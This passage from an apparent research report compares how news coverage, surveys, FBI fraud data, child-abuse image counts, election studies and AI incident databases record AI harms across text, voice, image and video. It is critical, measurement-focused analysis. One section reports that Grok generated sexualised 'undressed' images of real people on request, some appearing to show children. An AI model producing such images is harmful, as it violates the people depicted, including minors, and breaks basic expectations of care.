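Misuse is a very broad category that covers disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation, so a forged campaign video and a romance scam can be counted together. It also includes some complaints that have little to do with either. Misuse accounted for 43.1% of articles on AI harm in right-wing US outlets, the highest share for any political group, and part of that coverage was alarm that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda". The share in left-wing outlets was 36.2%, and they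 worried about AI spreading far-right content. Misuse can therefore make up a large share of coverage even when very few articles are about fraud.

The least covered category, at 9.3% of articles, was human-computer interaction, meaning overreliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of control over one's own decisions. This category includes emotional dependence on a chatbot. GPT-4o was also least accurate on it, with an F1 score of 0.76. The sample ends in October 2024, the month a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, so it can't be used to test the prediction that such deaths attract heavy coverage.

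Allaham and colleagues then compared the news with the documents behind the MIT repository. Misuse ranked second in the news and third in the documents, 71% of which mention it. Misinformation ranked around the middle in the news and last of the seven in the documents, 46% of which mention it. The team concludes that journalists favour tangible effects on society, while researchers pay more attention to technical failures and to what might go wrong.

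A difference of one place for misuse is too small to support much of a conclusion. The documents are also classifications of risk, meant to list everything, so a table can include romance scams even if its author has never studied them. Counts of what researchers work on, such as Raza's count of papers on deepfake detection, are far more lopsided.

Paywalls also limited the sample. The team lost more than four fifths of the articles it tried to download, and the rest came disproportionately from free outlets. Nobody knows whether coverage in subscription newspapers, which employ many of the reporters who investigate fraud, would have looked different.

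### Technology risks and business news

AI harms compete for news coverage with every other danger, and technology has been a small part of risk news. It made up 6% of the American articles that Bryce and colleagues collected, compared with 17% for health and almost a third for domestic affairs such as crime, schools and elections. None of their 32 topics was AI, but their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

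The closest precedent in their data is the theft of personal records. Press coverage of cybersecurity was moderate and fairly steady, and no breach, including those at Target, Yahoo, Equifax and Sony, was among the 14 events that stood out from ordinary risk news. The only technology story among the 14 was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which killed seven astronauts in one morning. AI fraud resembles the data breaches much more than the shuttle. But the comparison is slightly biased against technology stories, because an event needed at least 15 stories on each of two unusually busy days to qualify, which is hard in a category with so few stories.

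A lot of AI news isn't about harm. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) examined 56,468 articles mentioning generative AI that appeared on Naver, South Korea's biggest web portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. The study used a language model to group the articles' sentences, about 1.8 million in all, by topic. The six largest topics were all about technology and business: corporate products, robots, new business models, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, company profits, and investing in shares.

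Kim and Jung also collected 68,393 reader comments, taking the ten most-liked under each article. Many of these were about money too, including short selling and cryptocurrency losses. Fake news came up, but it was not among the six largest topics.

Kim and Jung measured how closely the wording of each topic in news articles and reader comments matched the definitions of 22 risks from earlier research, with 1 being a perfect match. Articles most closely matched cybersecurity (0.576) and misuse (0.558), while comments most closely matched misuse (0.507) and industry disruption (0.506). Job losses were in the top five for comments but not for articles. The South Korean government's guidelines on generative AI focus most on leaks of sensitive information and on hallucination, chatbots' tendency to state falsehoods fluently. Kim and Jung conclude that the press and the public worry about different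 things, and that the press had only a limited influence on what readers wrote.

This is weak evidence for a disagreement. By Kim and Jung's rule of thumb, a score below 0.5 means little, and three of the top five scores for comments were below it. A comment can also match a definition without expressing worry. One saying that fears of AI misuse are overblown would match the definition of misuse rather well. The search term is a bigger problem for anyone interested in neglected harms, because the collection would leave out a report on faked nudes that never used the words "generative AI". The collection also ends two months before the scandal over such fakes in Korean schools became national news in August 2024.

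### News about deepfakes

Gosse and Burkell (2020), in *Politics and Porn*, examined how journalists wrote about deepfakes in the technology's first years. The articles described four problems: deepfakes were too easy to make and spread, they created false beliefs, they undermined politics, and they put people into sexual content without their consent. Journalists emphasised these to different degrees, and the political threat, which was then mostly a forecast, tended to overshadow the sexual abuse that was already happening. The study used discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts present a subject, which is well suited to showing what journalists treat as the real problem but doesn't provide figures for comparing each problem's share of coverage with its share of harm.

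Later work hasn't filled that gap. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026) covers 308 articles from 19 newspapers in 19 countries, and identifies state and political actors among those who make, spread and support deepfakes. But all the articles were about the war between Russia and Ukraine. A sample limited to war coverage will turn up political deepfakes, and it can't show how often the same newspapers wrote about deepfakes of schoolgirls. Research on deepfake news therefore risks repeating the slant it ought to measure. A topic analysis on the website of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers reports from 1996 to 2024 and shows the subjects shifting in 2023 towards chatbots, deepfakes and image generation. These subjects come closer to describing types of media, but the deepfakes category still combines voice, image and video.

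Nobody appears to have published a count of news stories about AI harm by medium. The claim that video gets too much attention and voice and text too little is partly about news coverage, yet people repeat it as if someone had counted the stories.

The nearest available figures count incidents. IdentifAI, a company that sells deepfake detection, classed 45.6% of the deepfake incidents it tracked as video, 25.2% as mixed formats, 17.4% as still images, 10.5% as cloned voices and 1.3% as text, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. If every mixed case included a cloned voice, voice would play a part in 35.7% of incidents instead of 10.5%. The share for text is probably small mainly because most definitions of "deepfake" leave text out, so it may not reflect how often scammers use it. A tracking company is also much less likely to notice a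 phone call to a grandparent than a video on social media.

A proper count would not be hard. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 36,793 harmful effects into risk categories, and a model could be prompted in a similar way to record whether each case involved text, audio, images or video, whether the victim was famous, and whether the article reported an event or a prediction. The search would need terms such as "AI scam" and "cloned voice", because a search for "deepfake" alone would miss most stories about text.

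### What people fear and what they have met

The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who work on AI the same questions. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts. The gap was widest on how AI will affect work and relationships. Job losses made 56% of the public and 25% of the experts very or extremely concerned, and 57% and 37% were as concerned about people having less connection with one another. The two groups were similarly worried about inaccurate information from AI, with 66% of the public and 70% of the experts very or extremely concerned, and about biased decisions, with 55% of both.

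The public is therefore more worried than experts about some AI harms, but not about those closest to deception. Pew's experts also mostly build or study AI systems, and few are likely to have spent much time with fraud victims. Their expertise differs from that of the 21 specialists on Loth and colleagues' panel, who rated threats by medium. No large survey seems to have asked the public to rate threats this way, so the public's views can't yet be compared directly with the panel's.

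Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults for *Behind the Deepfake*, and 90.4% said they were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes. When asked about particular dangers, including child sexual abuse material, distrust of information and the manipulation of public opinion, at least 91.8% were concerned about each. Because nearly everyone was concerned about every danger, these figures can't show which one people would want the police or Parliament to deal with first. Questions that force people to choose between harms, or to divide a fixed budget among them, would be much more informative.

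Far fewer people had encountered harmful deepfakes than feared them. On average, 15% said they had been exposed to harmful deepfakes such as pornography and scams. Half had seen a deepfake of a celebrity and about a third had seen one of a politician, but only 5.7% remembered any of a set of well-known British political deepfakes. Even deepfakes that make the news during elections may therefore reach a small audience.

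*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found much higher numbers, partly because it asked about a wider range of harms. Two thirds of about 3,500 UK adults had encountered some AI-related harm at least a few times. The most common were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%). Fraud was as common as deepfakes, which doesn't fit the idea that people know AI harm mainly as fake video. But "encountered" covers both losing a pension to fraud and scrolling past an obvious fake.

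Surveys that ask about victims are rarer, and each covers one medium. Thorn (2025), an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*. About one in 17 said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them, and about one in eight knew someone who had been targeted. The security company McAfee (2023) surveyed around 7,000 adults in seven countries for *Beware the Artificial Impostor*, and 10% said they had personally been the target of an AI voice scam. That figure is less reliable, because McAfee sells protection against scams and respondents had no dependable way of knowing whether a voice on the phone was synthetic.

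Victims may not know that AI was used against them, which affects every survey of people's experiences as well as the complaints the FBI receives. AI-written text probably goes unnoticed most often, since a faked nude is usually discovered when someone recognises the face, and the family of a "kidnapped" grandchild learns within hours that the kidnapping was fake. Surveys and complaints can also overcount AI harms, because people who have read about AI scams may blame AI for a call from a human fraudster with a convincing accent.

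Hallucination is one text harm that users do notice. *Where Risk Travels* (Yao and Xi, 2026) surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about it. Those who perceived more hallucination also tended to think that the media were hyping the problem, and those who thought this saw more risk and were more inclined to share information about hallucination. The survey tested a second route, through the belief that the government was handling AI badly. That belief had no direct association with perceived risk and mattered only in combination with how much control people felt they had. Neither route was associated with more checking of the AI's answers.

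The survey recorded what users thought of the media but did not measure coverage. Someone already worried about hallucinations could easily think the news is full of them, so Yao and Xi describe their results as associations.

### Does coverage create concern?

News coverage and public concern often rise together, as they did in Chapel Hill, and either can drive the other. A real event, such as a wave of frauds, may also drive both.

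The arrival of ChatGPT may have increased both news coverage and public concern. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. The jump came in the same year as the surge in newspaper coverage that Vicsek and colleagues recorded, which suggests agenda-setting. But millions of people also started using chatbots that year, and many could see what the software might do to their jobs or their children's homework. These two sets of data can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the product. Concern also doesn't seem to follow the number of harmful events, because the OECD's monthly count more than tripled between 2022 and 2025 while concern levelled off after its first jump. Concern may have reached a ceiling, or it may depend more on the share of AI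 news that is about harm, which hasn't grown.

A correlation between news coverage and public concern can still be informative. If concern about a harm barely changed through years of heavy coverage, that would be evidence against the idea that news drives public worry about it. Coverage that rises before concern, while recorded harm stays flat, is more likely to be a cause than coverage that rises afterwards. But a correlation can't show that either the press or the public has judged the size of the danger correctly, because they can agree closely and both be wrong.

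Experiments can test whether news coverage changes people's concerns by randomly assigning what they see. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from damage AI is doing now. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

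Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about these harms than about extinction.

This result is good evidence against the crudest version of the crowding-out argument. But participants saw a few headlines once, whereas a newspaper reader sees thousands over several years. The study also compared distant dangers with present ones, so the result may not carry over to two present dangers of the same kind, such as forged political videos and cloned-voice fraud. Still, if a threat as dramatic as human extinction doesn't displace concern about bias, it would be a little surprising if forged political videos displaced concern about cloned-voice fraud.

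The more serious limit is that people can rate ten harms as very worrying without giving anything up, as the British answers about deepfakes show. Editors have to choose, because a front page has a fixed size and a reporter working on one story isn't working on another. In Bryce and colleagues' data, the opioid crisis and women's health were among the subjects that lost coverage to COVID-19. Political deepfakes could take coverage from distress calls in the same way without making readers any less afraid of the calls, and a survey of public concern would not show this.

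## Harm recorded in fraud, abuse and election data

The FBI began marking complaints that mention AI only in 2025, and a British charity has counted AI-made images of child abuse only since 2023. There is no comparable count for elections, so the evidence there consists of individual cases and studies done after the votes.

### AI in the FBI's fraud figures

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was almost $40,000, about twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from investment fraud, which causes large losses per victim and accounts for 71% of AI-linked losses but only 41% of losses overall.

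The bureau also describes the media that criminals use in four types of fraud. The percentages below are AI-linked losses as a share of all losses to each type.

| Type of fraud | AI-linked complaints | AI-linked losses | Share of all losses | Media the FBI names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% | Chat messages; fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives |
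| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% | Emails; cloned voices |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% | Fake profiles and scripted messages; cloned voices in distress calls |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% | Fake voices in video interviews |

Every row includes voice and three include writing, so the losses can't be split by medium. The employment figure also leaves out most of the danger. The FBI says applicants who use fake voices generally seem to want access to a company's computer network, and a complaint won't include what they do there later.

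The AI label misses victims who never noticed the AI, but it can also include crimes that didn't involve AI, because any reference to AI in a complaint is enough. Someone who put their savings into a fake "AI trading bot" will mention AI, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned about such offers in January 2024. Some of the $632 million may therefore come from ordinary fraud that was marketed as AI, but the FBI doesn't say how much.

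People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-linked ones. They may encounter AI less often or recognise it less often, and the data can't separate the two.

The crime types in the breakdown add up to 13,496 AI-linked complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints (40%) and $94.8 million (11%) unaccounted for. This shouldn't happen under the FBI's rules, which give each complaint exactly one crime type and allow the AI label only after that type is assigned. But the types in the table for all complaints also add up to only about 768,000 of the million, so the cause probably lies in how the bureau classifies complaints generally. The gap still affects any calculation of shares. Investment fraud, for example, is 19% of all AI-linked complaints but 32% of those included in the breakdown.

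The $5 million lost to distress scams is the most quoted figure for voice cloning and also the least certain. The FBI files these calls under confidence and romance fraud. It gives the $19 million for that category as losses "with a likely AI-nexus", but it attaches no such condition to the $5 million. If the $5 million covers only cloned voices, it is about a quarter of the $19 million. If it covers every call from a fake grandchild, it includes money taken by human actors and is too high for cloned distress calls. It is almost certainly too low for voice cloning as a whole, because it leaves out cloned voices in other crimes, such as a chief executive's voice ordering a transfer, or a staged kidnapping that the victim reports as extortion.

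Some harms barely show up in dollar losses. Of the AI-linked complaints, 214 involved the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, and their recorded losses totaled $9,866.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

Most fraud victims never report the crime to an authority, so some groups scale up the official totals. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion. It divides the official total of $893 million by 0.14, because 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults had told law enforcement.

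The Consumer Federation of America's biggest assumption is that money goes unreported at the same rate as incidents. It acknowledges that people may be more likely to report large losses, which would make its multiplier of 7.1 too high. The choice of survey matters even more. A 2025 Pew poll found that 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement, which would give an estimate of $3.4 billion. Research for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found that 2.6% of victims told a government agency, which would give $34 billion. The federation calls its choice conservative. For 2024, it put the cost of all fraud to consumers at $119 billion, while the FTC estimated that it could have been as much as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

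The multiplier corrects for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without mentioning AI. If only half of the complainants whose scammers used AI knew it, correcting for this would double the estimate. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also wrongly says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to the year's losses. The FBI counts AI-linked complaints in its total, so the $148 billion already includes the $6.3 billion.

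Applying the same multiplier to all reported losses leaves AI's share at 4.3%, so the size of the multiplier hardly matters to the question of neglect. A medium's share would rise only if its victims reported less often than victims of other media, and nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

### Fraud records outside the United States

In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the firm's finance chief in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped doubting the request after a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts. Police said the fraudsters had prepared the fake participants in advance from public footage. The fake participants gave instructions but hardly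 conversed.

Arup's loss is the standard example of video fraud, although the fraud began with a written message. The loss equals more than four fifths of the business email compromise losses that the FBI linked to AI across the whole United States in 2025. Because a single case can be that large, yearly totals for video fraud will vary widely, as deaths from terrorism do.

Hong Kong's security secretary told legislators in June 2024 that police had received three deepfake cases since the start of 2023. Police logged tens of thousands of frauds in that period. That October they arrested 27 people over a romance-baiting ring that had taken about $46 million. Its members chatted with victims by text and used AI-made faces when a victim asked for a video call.

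British banks record where a fraud started. UK Finance (2025), their trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report* that 70% of the cases in which customers were tricked into sending money in 2024 began online. Another 16% began with a phone call or text message, and these accounted for more than a third of the losses. Contact by phone therefore seems unusually expensive for victims, which is a reason to worry about cloned voices, but the figures combine calls with texts and don't record whether AI was used. American data on contact methods point to social media instead. According to the FTC, as quoted by the Consumer Federation of America, people reported losing far more to scams on Facebook alone than to scams by text or email. That comparison also doesn't show whether the Facebook scams used text, audio or video.

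### Counting images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds sexual images of children online and works to have them removed. Its analysts assess each file, so it can count videos separately from still images. They confirmed 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

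Much of that rise came from a switch from still images to video. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 15,036 AI-made images and videos over the two years, 8,029 of them in 2025. The total rose by just 14% from 2024 to 2025, according to the charity's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Without the videos, the number of still images fell by a third, from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Analysts told the charity that people who make this material seemed to be moving from pictures to video, and several free video models appeared in 2025.

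The number of confirmed still images has since risen again. The IWF confirmed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). At that pace, the year's total would be more than two and a half times that of 2025. Someone comparing media using only 2025 data would conclude that the problem had moved to video, but the figures for the next six months make that conclusion look wrong.

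The charity warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and on what the public reports. Reports containing AI material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, while the average number of files per report fell from about 36 to about 16. One forum with a large collection can therefore shift a year's total even if the amount of material that exists stays the same.

AI videos were still only 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed in 2025. But analysts placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

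Some of the newest videos include AI-made voices of children, and the IWF counts these as video. Its analysts have also found companion sites that offer explicit conversations with simulated child characters and generate criminal images alongside the chat, but the statistics include only the images.

A count can mislead badly when its label is too broad. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from technology companies, logged about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in material it was collecting to train AI models. These are serious crimes, but the totals could be misread as a surge in AI-made images, which the data don't show.

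### Counting victims of faked nudes

An image count doesn't show how many victims there are, because a thousand files may show the same child and some files show no real child. Reports by victims are a closer measure of harm. British children can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says they made 420 reports of images they believed someone had faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

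Surveys suggest that such reports capture a tiny part of the problem. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Britain has roughly 4 million people aged 13 to 17. If 1% of them had been victims, far below the rate that Thorn found among young Americans, there would be 40,000 victims, about a hundred times the number of reports for 2025.

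People can't report a fake they have never seen, so these surveys miss some cases. They also pick up false answers from careless respondents, which matters a lot when the true rate is 2%. The surveys also combine still images with video.

South Korea has unusually good official data. Police recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes in 2024, up from 180 the year before. In August 2024 journalists exposed Telegram groups in which members shared faked nudes of classmates and teachers. Raza cites a figure of more than 500 schools, which comes from lists that internet users compiled from those groups. Nobody could fully check the lists.

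Police recorded 297 of those cases in the first seven months of 2024, or about 42 a month. After the scandal became national news, the rate rose to about 180 a month for the rest of the year. A special police crackdown accounts for part of the increase, and some of it may be new abuse by people who learned of the technique from the news. But a fourfold jump within weeks is hard to explain unless victims had previously stayed silent, which means the police figures before August 2024 understated a large harm.

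At the end of December 2025, X users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs when asked in a public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* that about 3 million of these were sexualised, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted people in revealing swimwear as sexualised and did not examine the requests behind the images, so some of the 3 million may show invented people or adults who wanted such a picture.

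In January 2026, IWF analysts said they had found criminal images of girls who appeared to be 11 to 13 years old, which users of a dark-web forum claimed to have made with Grok. That month, the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into whether X had met its legal duties to assess and reduce such risks. Regulators can find a company in breach without counting victims, so the figures in the news were still the campaign group's.

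Outsiders could estimate the scale only because Grok posted its pictures in public. Most faked nudes come from apps and websites that show the result only to the customer. Graphika (2023), a firm that analyses social networks, found in *A Revealing Picture* that 34 such services had over 24 million visitors in one month. These visitors are potential abusers, and no one knows how many pictures each of them made.

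### Elections

Two audio recordings appear in nearly every account of AI and elections. One circulated two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both said it was fake. It spread during the legal quiet period before the vote, when the media had little room to respond. Šimečka's party came second with 18%, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 23%, and newspapers abroad asked whether a deepfake had decided the result.

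In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) found little support for that claim. They pointed to conditions that long predated the recording, such as politicians who spread pro-Russian falsehoods themselves and low trust in institutions. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or how many believed it.

The New Hampshire case is better documented. In January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, voters got calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. State officials estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording and said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. By that account, he was an availability entrepreneur who staged an event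 for people to remember. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2025.

Like the impersonation of the US Secretary of State, these cases had famous targets but no images, and journalists around the world covered them. A famous target therefore seems to matter more than video in attracting news coverage.

Studies after the 2024 elections mostly found less harm from AI than forecasters had feared. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that predictions of AI-driven chaos underestimated how hard it is to change votes. People get far more political messages than they can absorb, they mostly ignore or discount those from sources they distrust, and their choices depend heavily on party loyalty and the state of the economy. More or better-made false content therefore changes little unless it reaches people who would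 not otherwise have found something similar. The paper also warns that a focus on AI can distract from older threats to elections, including politicians who refuse to accept the results.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed every case in a collection by the magazine Wired and found no deceptive intent in half of them. Many campaigns had used AI to translate speeches or to make openly artificial advertisements. They estimated that content similar to the deceptive half would usually have cost little to make without AI, since an actor or ordinary editing software would have been enough. Stockwell (2024), at the Alan Turing Institute in London, found 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that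 fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the main voting periods of 2024.

This evidence is good for ruling out a flood of fakes but much weaker for judging whether any one fake mattered. Collections of viral cases leave out voice notes and text sent in private messages. Meta's figure covers only content that fact-checkers chose to rate. None of these methods could detect an effect of half a percentage point, which could decide a close race. Wired reported that political parties in India made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began in 2024, which shows how much can happen outside the collections. Many of the calls were authorised messages in a candidate's own voice, but no one followed up to find out what voters thought of them.

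Asking only whether fakes changed an election's result also excludes some of the people they hurt. The American Sunlight Project (2024), a group that studies disinformation, found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Such a deepfake may not change any votes but may still persuade its target, or other women, to leave politics. Counts of election fakes and most surveys of victims would miss it.

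Campaigns themselves used AI more openly in 2025. Before the Dutch election in October, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party were found to be running a Facebook page with AI-generated images of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, including some that showed him being arrested. Wilders apologised. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted and quickly deleted an AI-made video attacking Zohran Mamdani, who went on to win. Like the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly in Ireland, these episodes drew news coverage but had no measurable effect on the outcome. The largest recent case of suspected online manipulation, which led Romania's constitutional court to cancel a presidential election in December 2024, mainly involved coordinated TikTok accounts and hidden payments rather than deepfakes.

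### Why written harm rarely gets its own line

Criminals probably use machine-written text in more of these crimes than any other medium, yet hardly any records count it separately. For example, phishing consists largely of written messages, but only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints (0.4%) in the FBI's 2025 figures mentioned AI.

The true share of fraud involving AI must be far higher than the recorded share. In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) looked for machine-written text in malicious emails that a security company had caught. They estimated that by April 2025 language models had written at least half of spam and about 14% of business email compromise emails. Only 0.5% of the complaints the FBI received about business email compromise were labelled as involving AI. If machine-written emails succeeded as often as the others and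 took as much money on average, they would account for around $430 million of the $3 billion in losses, but only $30 million was recorded as involving AI.

That calculation shows how far off the official figure might be, but it is a poor estimate of the harm AI causes. Most of those fraudsters would otherwise have written the emails themselves, and Hao and colleagues found that attackers seemed to use the models mainly to polish and vary their wording. The extra loss due to AI could be a small part of the $430 million, or it could be larger if AI makes writing easy enough that criminals approach people they would previously have ignored.

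Evidence from inside the scam industry suggests that automated writing matters most in long cons. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting and concluded that 87% of the labour consists of structured conversation that a language model could take over. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped scammers write emotionally convincing messages. Neither source gives the number of people who lost money as a result. Chainalysis (2026), a company that traces cryptocurrency, measured scam revenue, which is closer to a measure of losses. Scam operations with payments to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for the others. This difference may not come from AI-written text, because large operations can afford more tools of every kind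 and the vendors also sell face-swapping software.

Chatbots also protect some people from fraud. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit one. Records of fraud losses don't include the losses that were prevented.

For influence campaigns, too, there is better evidence of output than of effect. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert campaigns that had used its models and judged that the models had not meaningfully increased any campaign's audience. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a Russian-linked news site before and after it adopted AI tools. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study is strong evidence that propaganda became easier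 to produce, but it doesn't measure whether the extra articles changed anyone's opinions.

Companies that run language models could fill part of this gap, because they have records of the scripts that scammers and propagandists request. No law enforcement agency has comparable records, but the companies publish only some cases, chosen partly to show their vigilance. Deaths after long conversations with chatbots are also a harm through text, and they are recorded mainly in lawsuits and incident databases.

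The table gives the best figure for each medium. None of them can be added together, since they count emails, dollars and files.

| Medium | Best figure | Source | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Language models wrote about 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025 | Hao and colleagues | Measures messages sent and gives no losses |
| Voice | Americans lost over $5 million to distress scams in 2025 | FBI | May include calls without AI, and omits cloned voices in other crimes |
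| Image | Analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 | IWF figure in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* | Depends on where analysts look, and leaves out adult victims |
| Video | Analysts confirmed 3,443 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 | Internet Watch Foundation | Counts files rather than children, and leaves out fraud and politics |

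## What AI incident databases catch and miss

AI incident databases put different kinds of harm on one list, such as a forged election video, a phone call with a cloned voice and a chatbot's bad advice. Records of fraud, abuse and elections are harder to compare because each measures harm in a different unit. But the people and software that compile incident databases take nearly all their entries from the news, which limits how well the databases can be used to compare harms.

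### Who compiles the three main databases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in the hope of doing for AI what public accident records had done for flying. Specialists investigate plane crashes, whereas the AI database relies on contributors, who submit articles through a web form, and editors, who review them and group those about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent in one. Almost all the reports were in English.

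Richards and colleagues decided not to use the number of reports attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, as a measure of press attention. They decided this after talking to one of the prolific submitters, who stops adding articles when further ones contain nothing new or when time runs out.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions, which people review by hand. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes disruption, loss or crisis. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) credit AIAAIC's classification of harms with including people who never used the AI system that hurt them.

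The OECD's monitor is by far the largest because software compiles it. In 2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it can count one event as several incidents when articles about it appear more than four days apart. A family's lawsuit over a suicide, for example, might become three incidents if articles appear when the lawyers file it, when a judge rules and when the parties settle. The monitor also includes some trend pieces and warnings about possible weaknesses. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excluded the monitor because nobody reviews its entries by hand and its definition of an incident is broader.

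### Why a list made from news can't show what the news neglects

If newspapers ignored cloned-voice scams completely, contributors would have no articles to submit and the OECD's software would have none to sort. The scams would make up 0% of both news coverage and recorded incidents, so a researcher comparing the two shares would find no neglect. If newspapers covered the scams too little, both shares would shrink together, and the comparison would still miss most of the neglect.

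The databases depend almost entirely on news. Popchanovska and colleagues were able to represent each of 9,705 entries from the three databases with a single media article. The AI Incident Database also accepts academic papers, court filings and social media posts, which slightly reduces its dependence on news.

The databases are more useful for showing that groups other than journalists neglect a harm, as Rao and colleagues did for AI developers and researchers. Institutions can also miss harms that the news doesn't cover. In early 2026, researchers developing a framework for classifying trends in AI incidents consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals. Across sectors, they described keeping up with AI harms through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches.

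### Five filters between a harm and a database

The same framework team describes the route into an incident database as a funnel with a series of filters:

- **Detection.** The harm has to happen in a form that somebody can notice. A woman may never learn that a colleague has made a fake nude of her.
- **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, which victims of romance-baiting may not.
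- **Recording.** Somebody has to make a record, and it has to survive. Chat logs often do, while most phone calls leave only a number and a time.
- **Disclosure.** The record has to reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist or a lawyer. Shame stops some victims, and companies worry about their reputations.
- **Capture.** A contributor or the software has to find the report. An English-speaking volunteer is unlikely to see a story in a Polish local paper.

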